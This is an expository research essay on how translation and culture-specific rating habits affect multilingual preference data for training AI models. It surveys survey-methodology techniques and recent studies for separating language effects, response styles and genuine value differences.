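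Developers can use simulated annotators to try out instructions or find items worth sending to people. To reach people missing from their online panels, they could pay a survey organisation to include a few comparisons in a face-to-face survey with a probability sample. An interviewer in Zimbabwe could read out the two replies to the grieving user in Shona or Ndebele and record the choice. If the developer's online annotators judged the same pairs, the gap remaining after weighting would show how far they differ from the population. Each judgement would cost far more than one from an online panel, but the developer would need only enough to estimate the gap.

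## What does translation do to preference data?

Someone has to translate the two replies to the grieving user before an interviewer in Zimbabwe can read them out in Shona or Ndebele. A developer who collects preference data in several languages may need to translate the prompts, the candidate answers, the instructions for annotators, and the labels on the rating scale. Poor wording in any of these can make two groups disagree even if they want the same thing.

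### Four places where meaning can shift

The prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" doesn't specify what the user has lost. A translator could keep the ambiguity in Portuguese with *perda* (loss), or write *luto* (mourning), which makes it clear that someone has died. Brazilian annotators who read *luto* may choose a religious reply more often than Americans who read "loss", even if the two groups are equally religious.

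Translation can give candidate answers unwanted associations. The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) describes a case from the European Values Study in which Spain's scores on a question about loyalty didn't fit the rest of its results, because the Spanish word suggested sexual faithfulness. If a chatbot praised a widow's loyalty to her late husband, a Spanish annotator might read the same word as advice not to remarry.

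Translating the instructions may change what their criteria mean. The English word "harmful" applies to both poisons and cruel remarks. A French translator might choose *nocif*, which often describes toxic substances, or *blessant*, which means hurtful. An atheist asked to pick the more *blessant* reply might choose one that promises a reunion in heaven, but not consider it *nocif* at all. Dorer makes a similar point about "fair", which can mean "just" or "equal" and will probably need a different translation for each meaning.

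Scale labels can be stronger in one language than in another. Dorer warns translators not to replace "extremely" with a word for "very", because nothing can go beyond "extremely". Suppose the top of a five-point scale is "extremely harmful" in one language and "very harmful" in another. If the weaker label moves 20% of annotators from 4 to 5, the average rises by 0.2 points, which is two thirds of the gap between the African-Islamic and English-speaking zones in D3CODE. D3CODE avoided this problem by using only English.

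This has happened in real surveys. *Overview* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of the University of Michigan's guidelines, cites an analysis of health ratings from China, Germany, Sweden and the United States. Inconsistent translations of the label "fair" led to different distributions of answers. Developers who collect only comparisons avoid most problems with scale labels, but the other three problems remain.

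### How survey researchers translate

The best-known check on a translated questionnaire is back-translation. A second translator translates the questionnaire back into the original language, and researchers compare the result with the original. The method appeals to anyone who can't read the target language.

Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give examples of back-translation succeeding and failing. A German translator translated charities' "campaigning" as *Wahlkampf*, and the back-translation, "election campaigning", exposed the mistake. Another translator used *depressiv*, which suggests the illness, for someone who felt "downhearted and depressed". The back-translator wrote "depressed", which matched the original English and hid the problem. In a third case, "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation",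 which wrongly suggested a mistranslation.

*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) studied back-translations from a European survey on quality of life. Additional people who compared the same back-translations with the original questions were inconsistent about which contained errors. Native speakers who checked the translations directly found many problems that back-translation had missed. Back-translation's basic weakness is that nobody assesses the text that respondents will read.

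Mohler and colleagues instead recommend TRAPD, a team procedure developed by the survey methodologist Janet Harkness and named after its five steps: translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. At least two translators work independently, then go through their versions with a reviewer who understands questionnaires. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements. The team tests the translation on a small group and records its decisions throughout, including any failure to find an equivalent. The European Values Study, which supplied some of the survey answers behind PLURAL, used this procedure for its 2017 questionnaire, according to *The TRAPD method for survey translation*.

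Two independent drafts can reveal choices that a single translator would make without noticing. If one translator writes *perda* and the other *luto*, the team has to discuss what "loss" means in the prompt. But teams make mistakes too. Dorer reports that one country's team translated "wealthy" as "healthy", and other teams copied the error when they consulted each other about a shared language.

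An accurate translation may still not work as a question. In *Assessment*, another chapter of the Michigan guidelines, Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016) describe focus groups on the Spanish version of a US survey about sexual behaviour. Participants didn't know several terms the researchers had thought unproblematic. Statistical tests of measurement invariance can find further problems, but pretests are often too small for these tests.

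TRAPD is popular, but there is little experimental evidence for it. Behr and Hanke wrote in 2019 that the field lacked data comparing TRAPD with back-translation, and proposed an experiment to collect some. They cited two earlier experiments, both on health questionnaires. In one, an expert committee added value but back-translation did not.

### Writing for several languages at once

Some translation problems are easier to solve before the original wording is final. The European Social Survey writes its questions in English but asks translators to try translating them while the designers can still change the wording. For the eleventh round, translators translated the draft into Italian and, less thoroughly, into German and Polish. Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, uses English and French as source languages from the start. In a related method called decentering, researchers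 revise the original and the translation together, so that neither depends on the other language's idioms.

A developer could do the same with annotation instructions. They could ask separately whether a reply might injure someone and whether it might hurt someone's feelings, instead of looking for a French equivalent of "harmful". Both questions are easier to translate, and the answers are more informative even in English.

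Candidate answers are harder to translate than instructions because there are so many of them and because they have faults that annotators are supposed to notice. The European Social Survey tells its translators to reproduce even the weaknesses of a question. This matters more for preference data, because if a translator tidies up a clumsy answer, annotators in the second language are no longer judging the same pair. Full TRAPD is practical for a page of instructions, which affects every judgement. For thousands of answers, a developer will usually have to check a sample of the translations or collect answers written in the target language.

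### Machine-translated preferences

Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025) note in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation* that cross-national surveys avoid machine translation because poor translations increase measurement error. Developers of multilingual preference data have often used machine translation, although Community Alignment used professional translations.

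Okapi, a 2023 project by Lai and colleagues, was an early attempt at RLHF in many languages. According to *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), Lai and colleagues translated English instructions into other languages, had a model answer them, translated the answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. They then trained a reward model on the rankings. ChatGPT therefore judged English versions of answers that users would read in other languages.

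Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) report in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that multilingual models with no preference training outperformed the Okapi models. They suspected that translation had damaged the data. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

A more direct test suggests that translating answers before judging them can destroy the preference signal. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derived a reward model from a version of Llama 3 trained on English preferences, used it to choose between answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French, and compared its choices with GPT-4o's. When a language model first translated the answers into English, the reward model's choices matched GPT-4o's only 46–48% of the time, no better than guessing. They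 matched 54–57% of the time when it scored the original answers with the original prompts, and 61–69% when it scored them with English prompts.

The test used about 100 pairs per language and judged them with GPT-4o rather than people. A better translator might have lost less. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of translating every answer into English so that one reward model can score it.

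### Values or fluency?

Dang and colleagues tried to make translation artefacts useful. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages and collected two answers to each. Command R+, a model trained for multilingual use, answered directly in the target language. An older model, Command, answered in English, and the researchers machine-translated its answer. A reward model then ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time.

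This was partly deliberate, since the researchers wanted to steer their model away from the stilted style of translated text. But the 91% doesn't measure the harm from translation alone, because the translated answers also came from a different model and no person ranked them. Translating Command R+'s own English answers would have been a fairer test.

Whatever caused the pattern, a reward model could match 91% of these labels by preferring text that doesn't read like a translation. It would have learned about fluency, possibly without learning anything about values. The danger is greatest when one point of view appears mostly in translated answers. If the secular replies to the grieving user were written in Portuguese and the religious ones translated from English, annotators could reject the religious replies for their awkward phrasing. A reward model trained on those labels might then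 score all religious replies lower.

Adding languages to the preference data raised the trained model's win rate over its starting model from 46.4% with English data alone to as much as 53.4% with all 23 languages. Some of that gain may come from learning to avoid translated style, which the English data couldn't teach because neither answer in it was a translation. The main test excluded prompts with cultural or geographic references, so it provides little evidence about whether the model had learned different cultures' values.

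### When the preferred answer changes with the language

Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench by translating about 2,900 items from RewardBench into 23 languages. They removed items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". Each item kept its English label, so a reward model scored a point if it chose the answer preferred in English.

All the reward models scored lower in the other languages. Language models prompted to act as judges lost 3% on average, while the other two kinds of reward model lost more than 8%. Every model sometimes chose a different answer in translation than in English. Most of these inconsistencies were in general chat, which has fewer objectively correct answers than reasoning or safety. Better machine translation raised scores by 1–3%, so translation quality explains at least part of the loss.

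The benchmark assumes that the better answer in English is also better in Hindi or Indonesian. To test this, Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between the translated answers.

| Language | Agreement with the English label at first | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

The refinement behind the later, more reassuring figures changed labels as well as removing bad translations. In most of the disagreements, a native speaker had preferred a helpful answer to a refusal on a safety item. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as annotation errors, talked to the annotators and updated the labels to reflect what the items were supposed to test. That makes sense for a benchmark with a fixed safety standard, but we can't tell from the final figures whether Indonesians want a chatbot to refuse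 as often as the benchmark requires.

The paper gives three Indonesian examples of changed preferences. In one, an anxious user asks about herbal remedies such as valerian root, and the chatbot either explains how to prepare them or refuses. In another, the user wants to "destroy" an opponent at chess, and one answer offers strategy tips while the other refuses to help harm anyone. The verb may sound more violent in translation, which could change the preference for reasons unrelated to values. However, the examples are hard to interpret because the text describes them as disagreements between a native speaker and the English label, while the caption describes them as disagreements between a native speaker and a reward model.

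### Native judgements

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. The dataset has 3,490 questions about subjects such as social norms, proverbs and everyday customs. Annotators rated answers from nine language models for cultural appropriateness on a scale of 1 to 10. Most questions originated in the three languages, but the researchers translated a few by hand from English collections.

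Guo and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train four models on CARE and on three other preference datasets. UltraFeedback and OpenOrca contained machine-made preferences translated from English, while HelpSteer3 contained untranslated human judgements of general requests. The table shows the average scores out of 10 that GPT-4o gave the models' answers to 150 new questions about Chinese culture.

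| Training data | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca, translated | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| HelpSteer3, native | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| CARE, native and cultural | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

Across the three languages, CARE beat the translated datasets in 19 of 20 comparisons, but its cultural content may explain most of this advantage. Its training questions came from the same collection as the test questions, while the translated datasets covered general topics. HelpSteer3, which is native but also covers general topics, beat the translated datasets in only six of 12 comparisons. CARE's results therefore aren't good evidence that native judgements are better than translated ones.

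Guo and colleagues could isolate the effect of translation by machine-translating CARE into English and back, then training a second set of models on the result. The questions and preferences would be the same, so any difference between the two sets of models would come from the changes in wording.

CARE is also better evidence about cultural knowledge than about conflicting values. When a second group of annotators rated a sample of the answers, agreement was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Annotators who agree this closely are probably judging mostly whether an answer gets their culture right. Brazilians could agree that both replies to the grieving user get their culture right and still disagree about which is better.

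### Separating language from values

Suppose 30% of Americans choose the religious reply in English and 50% of Brazilians choose it in Portuguese. The 20-point gap could come from the translated text, the language people answered in, or their values. Collecting more data the same way would not separate these causes, because every American would still read English and every Brazilian would still read Portuguese.

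A developer could instead recruit people in both countries who speak both languages, and randomly assign each person to one of them. The results might look like this:

| Share choosing the religious reply | In English | In Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual Americans | 30% | 38% |
| Bilingual Brazilians | 42% | 50% |

Annotators in each country read a randomly assigned language, so the 8-point difference between the columns is an effect of language. The 12-point difference between the rows is a difference between the groups, since both read the same text. If the language effect were larger in one country than in the other, the developer could not split the gap so cleanly between language and group. The developer would also need about 600 Brazilians per language for a good chance of detecting an 8-point effect if each annotator judges only this pair.

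The language effect still combines the effects of the replies' wording and the language of the task. To separate them, the developer could show some bilinguals Portuguese replies with English instructions, and others English replies with Portuguese instructions. The developer could also show different annotators independent translations of the same replies. If their choices depend on which translation they see, the wording is at least partly responsible.

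Another design measures how much annotators penalize a reply for sounding translated. The developer prepares two versions of each reply with the same content, one written in Portuguese and one translated from English. Half the annotators see the religious reply in its native version and the secular reply in translation, and the other half see the reverse. If 65% choose the religious reply in the first case and 45% in the second, translation lowers a reply's share by about 10 points. The average of the two shares, 55%, is a rough estimate of how many would choose the religious reply if neither reply had that disadvantage.

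Natural comparisons are cheaper but less conclusive. Annotators in Brazil and Portugal can read the same Portuguese text, although some words will differ in meaning or tone. The European Social Survey adapts its English questionnaire for Britain and Ireland for this kind of reason. A developer can also compare languages within one country. In Lithuania, for instance, the survey tested draft questions in Lithuanian and Russian. But mother tongue isn't randomly assigned, so the two groups may differ in their values as well as in the questionnaires they read.

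Bilingual annotators may be younger, more educated or more familiar with American culture than their neighbours. A bilingual Brazilian may also think of family and church when reading Portuguese and of work when reading English, in which case part of the "language effect" is cultural. The developer can check whether bilinguals differ from other Brazilians by giving the Portuguese version to Brazilians who speak only Portuguese. If they choose the religious reply much more often than the bilinguals do, the 12-point difference between the bilingual groups probably understates the difference between the two countries.

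## How do rating habits differ between cultures, and can they be corrected?

Even with a perfect translation, annotators may use the answer scale differently. One might rate every reply they dislike a 5 for harm, while another saves 5 for the worst reply they can imagine. Survey researchers call such a habit a response style if it appears regardless of what the person is rating.

Acquiescent responding is a tendency to agree, or to give high ratings, regardless of content. Extreme responding is a tendency to choose the end points. On a five-point scale, the usual measures are

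acquiescence = number of items rated 4 or 5 / number of items rated

extremity = number of items rated 1 or 5 / number of items rated

Midpoint responding is the share of ratings that are 3s. Some researchers use a person's average rating to measure acquiescence instead. All these measures need a varied set of items. If an annotator rates 20 bomb-making guides as extremely harmful, their extremity is 1, but that score reflects the content of the guides rather than a habit of choosing extreme ratings.

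Socially desirable answering means giving answers that make you look good. It depends on what the content is, so counting 1s and 5s won't detect it. In a devout town, an annotator might rate the religious reply to the grieving user highly to look respectable.

### How much do cultures differ?

In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. Participants rated 19 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), with nearly half worded in the opposite direction from the rest. Differences between cultural groups accounted for 25% of the variation between people in acquiescence and 26% in extremity.

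That is much more than the roughly 5% of variation between annotators that cultural zones explained in the safety datasets, so rating habits could plausibly account for some of those zone effects. But three quarters of the variation in style was between people in the same group, so a single correction for each country would be wrong for many people. Researchers recruited the volunteers through friends, community groups and students' relatives, which may also explain some of the differences between groups.

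It is less clear which cultures have which habits. Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005) studied about 18,000 people in 19 countries, though they could measure acquiescence in only ten. Extreme responding was more common in countries with high power distance, meaning that people accept large inequalities of power, and in countries that value competition and achievement. Acquiescence was more common in collectivist countries, where people put more weight on belonging to a group, but less common where power distance was high. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2022) summarises a study of 26 countries that also linked acquiescence to collectivism but found more of it where power distance was high. A developer therefore can't safely predict a country's rating habits from its scores on these cultural dimensions.

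Region is also a poor guide to rating habits. In Harzing's study, Russians and Poles often disagreed with statements and seldom chose the midpoint, while Bulgarians and Lithuanians did the reverse. Among the 26 countries, respondents in Japan agreed with statements least often and chose the midpoint most often. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the midpoint but rarely disagreed. Ethnic Chinese respondents in Malaysia generally had habits between those of Malays and those of people in China.

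The habits also depend on the question format. Smith and colleagues gave the same people 21 short portraits, such as someone who likes to do things in an original way, and asked how similar each person was to them. People who tended to agree with the statements were not especially likely to find the portraits similar to themselves. On the statements, acquiescence was higher in cultures that favour harmony and similarity to others, but on the portraits it was higher in cultures that favour self-reliance. Extremity carried over better from one format to the other. Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross‐national comparisons*, likewise found that national differences in response style changed with the format. A correction estimated from an agree-disagree questionnaire may therefore not work for ratings of chatbot answers.

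Asking everyone to answer in English can hide cultural differences. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier work in which countries differed less when people answered in English than in their own language, possibly because people who lack confidence in a language choose answers near the middle of the scale. If so, English-only datasets such as D3CODE and CREHate may understate some cultural differences even as other rating habits exaggerate them.

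### The same ranking with different numbers

Suppose three annotators rate the same four chatbot answers for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

| Annotator | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

All three rank the answers identically. But if a developer counts only a rating of 5 as a flag, A and C each flag two answers and B flags none. The developer would record a disagreement about whether answers 3 and 4 are acceptable, and a reward model could learn it.

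The most common correction is to standardise within each person:

standardised rating = (rating − the annotator's mean) / the annotator's standard deviation

This turns every row into −1, −1, 1, 1, and the disagreement disappears. If B avoids the ends of the scale, that is the right result. But B may have used the scale as intended and believe that answers 3 and 4 are harmful, though not extremely so. C may really think that even the first two answers do moderate harm. Standardising would then erase real differences in severity, and we can't tell from the 12 ratings which explanation is correct.

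Harzing and colleagues also report a warning from the survey literature against standardising ratings unless a questionnaire covers many different subjects. A person's average over many unrelated questions is evidence of their rating habits. If they rate only 40 offensive comments, their average may mostly reflect what they think about offensive speech.

Standardising also assumes that annotators rated comparable material. If one annotator gives 1, 2, 1, 2 to four mild answers and another gives 4, 5, 4, 5 to four dangerous ones, both sets of ratings become −1, 1, −1, 1. This is a serious problem for PRISM, whose participants rated answers in their own conversations. It matters less when all annotators judge the same items or each judges a random sample from the same pool.

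### Balanced questions

A developer can reduce acquiescence by asking about the same quality in opposite directions. Suppose an annotator rates how far they agree that a reply is harmful and, later, that it is safe. Reversing the second rating and averaging gives

harm = (harmful + (6 − safe)) / 2

If an annotator's real opinion is 2 for "harmful" and 4 for "safe", the harm score is (2 + 2) / 2 = 2, because the "safe" rating is reversed before averaging. An annotator with the same opinion who adds a point to every rating gives 3 and 5, and the score is still (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Agreeing with both statements also reveals the habit, which is how Johnson and colleagues measured it.

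Balancing doesn't correct extreme responding. If the annotator stretches 2 and 4 to 1 and 5, the harm score falls to 1. Balancing also assumes that the two statements are opposites in every language. Some annotators may consider a reply neither harmful nor safe because it contains nothing dangerous but could lead to a risky conversation.

### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, introduced a correction that uses descriptions of invented people, called anchoring vignettes. People in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, then rated several invented people's say on the same scale. One vignette describes Moses, who lacks clean drinking water, can't vote, and feels that nobody in the government cares. Everyone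 reads about the same Moses, so if two groups rate his say differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

The simplest correction replaces each person's rating with its position among their own ratings of the vignettes. With two vignettes, there are five possible positions:

1. below the lower vignette
2. equal to the lower vignette
3. between the two
4. equal to the higher vignette
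5. above the higher vignette

In the original ratings, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted out its ruling party in an election that observers judged free and fair. After the correction, the order reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses. The samples were 430 people from two Chinese provinces and 551 from three Mexican ones, so they don't represent the two countries, but the reversal shows that raw averages can rank groups in the wrong order.

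The method rests on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way when rating themselves as when rating the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the quality being rated, apart from random error. King and colleagues try to meet the second assumption by describing concrete circumstances in the vignettes.

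A developer could correct for different rating habits by asking every annotator to rate the same two chatbot answers along with the new ones. Suppose one of the two contains a mild insult and the other a threat, and higher ratings mean worse answers. Annotator D rates the insult 2 and the threat 4, annotator E rates them 1 and 3, and both rate a new answer 3. D places the new answer between the insult and the threat, while E places it level with the threat, so E probably considers it worse than D does.

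For moral judgements, however, assuming vignette equivalence may rule out the differences the developer wants to measure. If people in one country consider insults more harmful, the correction will remove this difference as if it were a rating habit. Vignettes work better for concrete criteria, such as the number of factual errors in an answer. For harm, the developer would need examples that every group judges equally severe, and would have to establish this with evidence other than the ratings being corrected, which interviews could help provide.

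Vignettes also take annotators' time. King and colleagues offer a statistical model that requires only some respondents to rate them. It estimates where people with different characteristics draw the lines between adjacent answers, then applies those estimates to everyone else. This saves money but assumes that the chosen characteristics predict rating habits well.

### Latent-variable models

A latent-variable model treats the harm of an answer as something nobody observes directly and estimates it together with annotators' habits. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For two neighbouring points on a scale, k − 1 and k,

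log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ(comment) − δ(question) − α(annotator) − τ(k)

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on the question, α is how high a bar the annotator sets, and τ is the threshold for moving up from point k − 1 to point k. Suppose the terms other than α add up to 1. Among ratings at one of these two points, an annotator with α = 0 picks the higher one 73% of the time, and an annotator with α = 1 picks it 50% of the time.

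The model can compare annotators who judged different comments, as long as enough shared comments connect them. Sachdeva and Boudol used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 comments. Seventy reference comments, each judged by more than 200 people, connected the annotators.

But α is no easier to interpret than an annotator's mean. An annotator who rarely rates speech as hateful could be doing so out of habit or from a considered view that little speech is hateful. The basic model also gives all annotators the same thresholds, so it corrects for someone who rates everything higher but not for someone who favours both ends of the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to human and machine ratings of summaries, which allows each group its own thresholds. A developer could fit a separate model for each country,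 but would then need a question or item that works the same way in all of them to connect the scales.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared people with nine language models and did not compare cultures. Both groups put the comments in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.92, but the models set a much higher bar than people for saying that a comment dehumanises its target or calls for violence or genocide. On those questions, the models' thresholds were also out of order, so a higher point on the scale did not reliably mean more of the quality. Agreement among the models on the violence question was still 0.76, where 1 is perfect, so high agreement between annotators is not enough to show that a scale works.

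### What measurement invariance permits

Before comparing countries, survey researchers test for measurement invariance, the condition that a question and its scale work the same way in every group. The usual test needs several questions about one underlying attitude. For each question and group, it estimates

rating = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how much the rating rises when the attitude rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected rating when the attitude is zero. Invariance has levels, and each level includes the one before.

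| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The general structure of the attitude |
| Metric | The loadings too | Relationships, such as how much harm ratings rise with religiosity in each country |
| Scalar | The intercepts too | Average attitudes |

If one country's annotators add half a point to some questions but not others, metric invariance can hold while scalar invariance fails. Researchers could then test whether religiosity predicts harm ratings more strongly in Brazil than in Japan, but not whether Brazilians see more harm on average.

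Passing all three levels doesn't rule out a response style. If people in one country add half a point to every question, and all the questions point the same way and have equal loadings, the shift will appear in the test as a difference in attitude. A uniform stretch in their ratings can likewise look like more varied opinions. Including questions that point in opposite directions makes a uniform shift visible, because agreeing with everything then raises the estimated attitude on some questions and lowers it on others.

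Some of the value scores common in AI research may lack even the lower levels of measurement invariance. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites an analysis by Alemán and Woods, which found that outside advanced post-industrial democracies, the World Values Survey's value orientations lacked the configural and metric invariance that meaningful comparison requires. This casts doubt on precise distances on the Inglehart-Welzel map, though not on its use for recruiting a wide range of people. The paper also cites researchers who found metric invariance for the European Social Survey's short portraits. By itself, metric invariance allows comparisons of relationships between variables but not of national averages.

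Preference data have a more basic problem, because developers often ask annotators to judge responses by a single word. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. If those readings vary by country, an average helpfulness score combines different qualities. Personalising the model would then be the wrong response, since annotators might agree if the developer asked about each quality separately.

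### Does pairwise comparison escape?

Annotators A, B and C would make the same choices if asked which of two answers is less harmful. They would all pick answer 1 over answer 3, for example, and none would have a preference between 1 and 2. Suppose an annotator's rating is f(u), where u is their opinion of an answer and f is any increasing function. The answer they think is better always gets the higher rating, whatever f is. Comparisons therefore remove both shifts and stretches of the scale, without the developer having to estimate either.

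Harzing and colleagues tested two related remedies with business students in 16 countries, one of which was to replace a five-point scale with a seven-point one. Midpoint answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2% and extreme answers from 28.2% to 23.2%. Response habits also became more alike across countries. The F-statistic, which compares variation between countries with variation within them, fell by 69% for midpoint answers and 43% for extreme answers, but by only 28% for acquiescence, the tendency to agree. Part of the fall in midpoint and extreme answers is automatic, since even random answers hit any given point less often on a longer scale. Different students also used the two scales, years apart, and some of the questions differed.

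The other remedy was ranking: students read short management problems and picked their three favourite solutions, so there was no rating scale for their habits to affect. Grouping countries by these rankings matched the groups in the GLOBE study more closely than grouping them by ratings did. This is modest evidence for ranking, because the ranked and rated questions covered different subjects and GLOBE itself relied on ratings.

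Comparisons alone don't show whether an annotator considers both answers harmless or both dangerous. Developers often need to know this to decide which answers to block, so they have to collect ratings or yes-or-no judgements, which again depend on where each annotator draws the line.

Asking annotators to choose between answers instead of rating them leaves several other problems unsolved. Annotators may still favour whichever answer they see first. If the form forces a choice, people with no preference must still pick an answer, and their picks are recorded as data. Adding a "no preference" button can bring back a form of midpoint responding, because some people will press it more readily than others. Different readings of "helpful" and a wish to look respectable affect choices as much as ratings.

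Unreliable choices can also make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 80% of annotators in each of two countries prefer the same reply, but those in one country are reading a second language and choose at random a quarter of the time. In that country, the reply will win 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5% of comparisons. The gap between the replies' Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.97, much as it might if opinion were more evenly divided.

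Response styles fully affect the data again when developers ask how strongly people prefer an answer. *Diverging Preferences* counted a pair as contested only if at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. If people in one country avoid words like "much better", their disagreements will often fall below that threshold, and the country will seem more united than it is. The same habit would give them less influence over a reward model that treats strong preferences as larger gaps between answers. Developers can avoid this by training only on which answer each person chose, but they then lose any real information about intensity that the scale contained.

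### Tests on judgements of AI output

The most direct cross-cultural test of how people judge AI output used music. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) played people short clips that a music generator had made from prompts for sweet, sour, bitter and salty music. The 140 participants in Japan, 104 in Argentina and 117 in Italy rated each clip from 1 to 5 on 12 descriptors, including the four tastes, emotions such as anger, and hot and cold.

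| | Japan | Argentina | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.69 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Share of ratings at 1 or 5 | 26% | 48% | 47% |

Spanio and colleagues treat the average rating as a measure of acquiescence, which would make the Japanese participants the most acquiescent. Yet Japan was the least acquiescent of Harzing's 26 countries. The studies' different measures may explain the difference in results. Most descriptors don't fit most clips, so the natural rating is often 1. Someone who gives 1 to eight descriptors and 4 to the other four averages 2.0. Someone who hears the same thing but avoids the end of the scale, giving 2 instead of 1, averages 2.67. The Japanese ratings could therefore be higher because participants avoided the end points, even if they had no tendency to agree.

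The researchers then standardised each participant's ratings and refitted their model. The overall difference between countries, which had accounted for about 7% of the variation left after the model's other terms, fell to almost nothing. They conclude that most of this difference came from how people used the scale. But it would have disappeared whether it came from rating habits or from a real difference in what people heard, because standardising sets every participant's average, and therefore every country's, to zero.

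After the correction, countries still differed in which descriptors they matched to which clips, and these effects were about as large as before. For example, listeners in Italy and Japan mostly called the rough, dissonant clips sour, while Argentines called them bitter. This pattern is better evidence of cultural differences because a general habit of giving high or central ratings can't produce it. Translation might still explain it, since each group read the descriptors in its own language.

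The descriptors also grouped differently in each country. The three pairs of countries scored between 0.46 and 0.78 on a measure of similarity for which researchers usually require 0.95 to call two structures equivalent. The analysis was exploratory, and the Italian result was unstable, but the low scores suggest that even configural invariance fails. Comparing how "sour" the clips sounded in Japan and Argentina would then be risky even if raters in both countries had identical rating habits.

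Participants also heard two clips made from the same prompt, one by the original generator and one by a version with extra training, and moved a slider from 0 to 10 to show which they preferred. On average, Argentines and Italians favoured the newer version by a little under half a point. The Japanese average was 0.15 points towards the original, not clearly different from neutral. Midpoint responding doesn't explain this well, because Japanese participants who shared the preference but used less of the slider would still have answered mostly on the newer version's side of 5. Nationality may not be the reason either, since the Japanese group was younger, with an average age of 27 compared with 34 in Italy and 42 in Argentina, and had a larger share of women.

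Wightman and colleagues looked for the same problem when comparing language models' answers with people's. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and, for the questions that every model answered, scored how close each model's answers were to those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They then checked whether the results simply reflected how often people chose extreme answers, and calculated the scores of an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. People's tendency to choose extreme answers did not explain the main differences between groups, but it may have contributed to them for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often answered near the middle.

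Those two models also had the highest overall scores. A closeness score favors cautious answers, because the midpoint is never far from anyone's answer. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 is 1.2 points away on average, while one that always answers 5 is 2 points away. A high score may therefore mean that a model's answers reflect people's values, or only that they stay near the midpoint.

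Very few studies have run comparable tests on preference data, and no published study seems to have measured response styles across countries and then checked whether correcting for them changes a reward model. Researchers could make a first attempt with PRISM, whose participants scored up to four answers to their opening message on the same slider. They could measure how often people from each region used the ends of the slider, then train one reward model on the size of the gaps between scores and another only on the order of the scores. If the two models ranked answers differently for some regions, rating habits would be one likely cause.

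For a new dataset, the same annotators in several countries could both rate and compare a shared set of answers, with a few balanced questions and vignettes added. Suppose Brazilians rate the religious reply to the grieving user 4.5 and the secular one 4.1, while Japanese annotators give them 3.4 and 3.2. If 60% of annotators in both countries choose the religious reply when they compare the two directly, the ratings are not a good reason to train the model differently for Brazil and Japan. If 60% choose it in Brazil and 40% in Japan, a difference in how people use the scale can't explain the gap.
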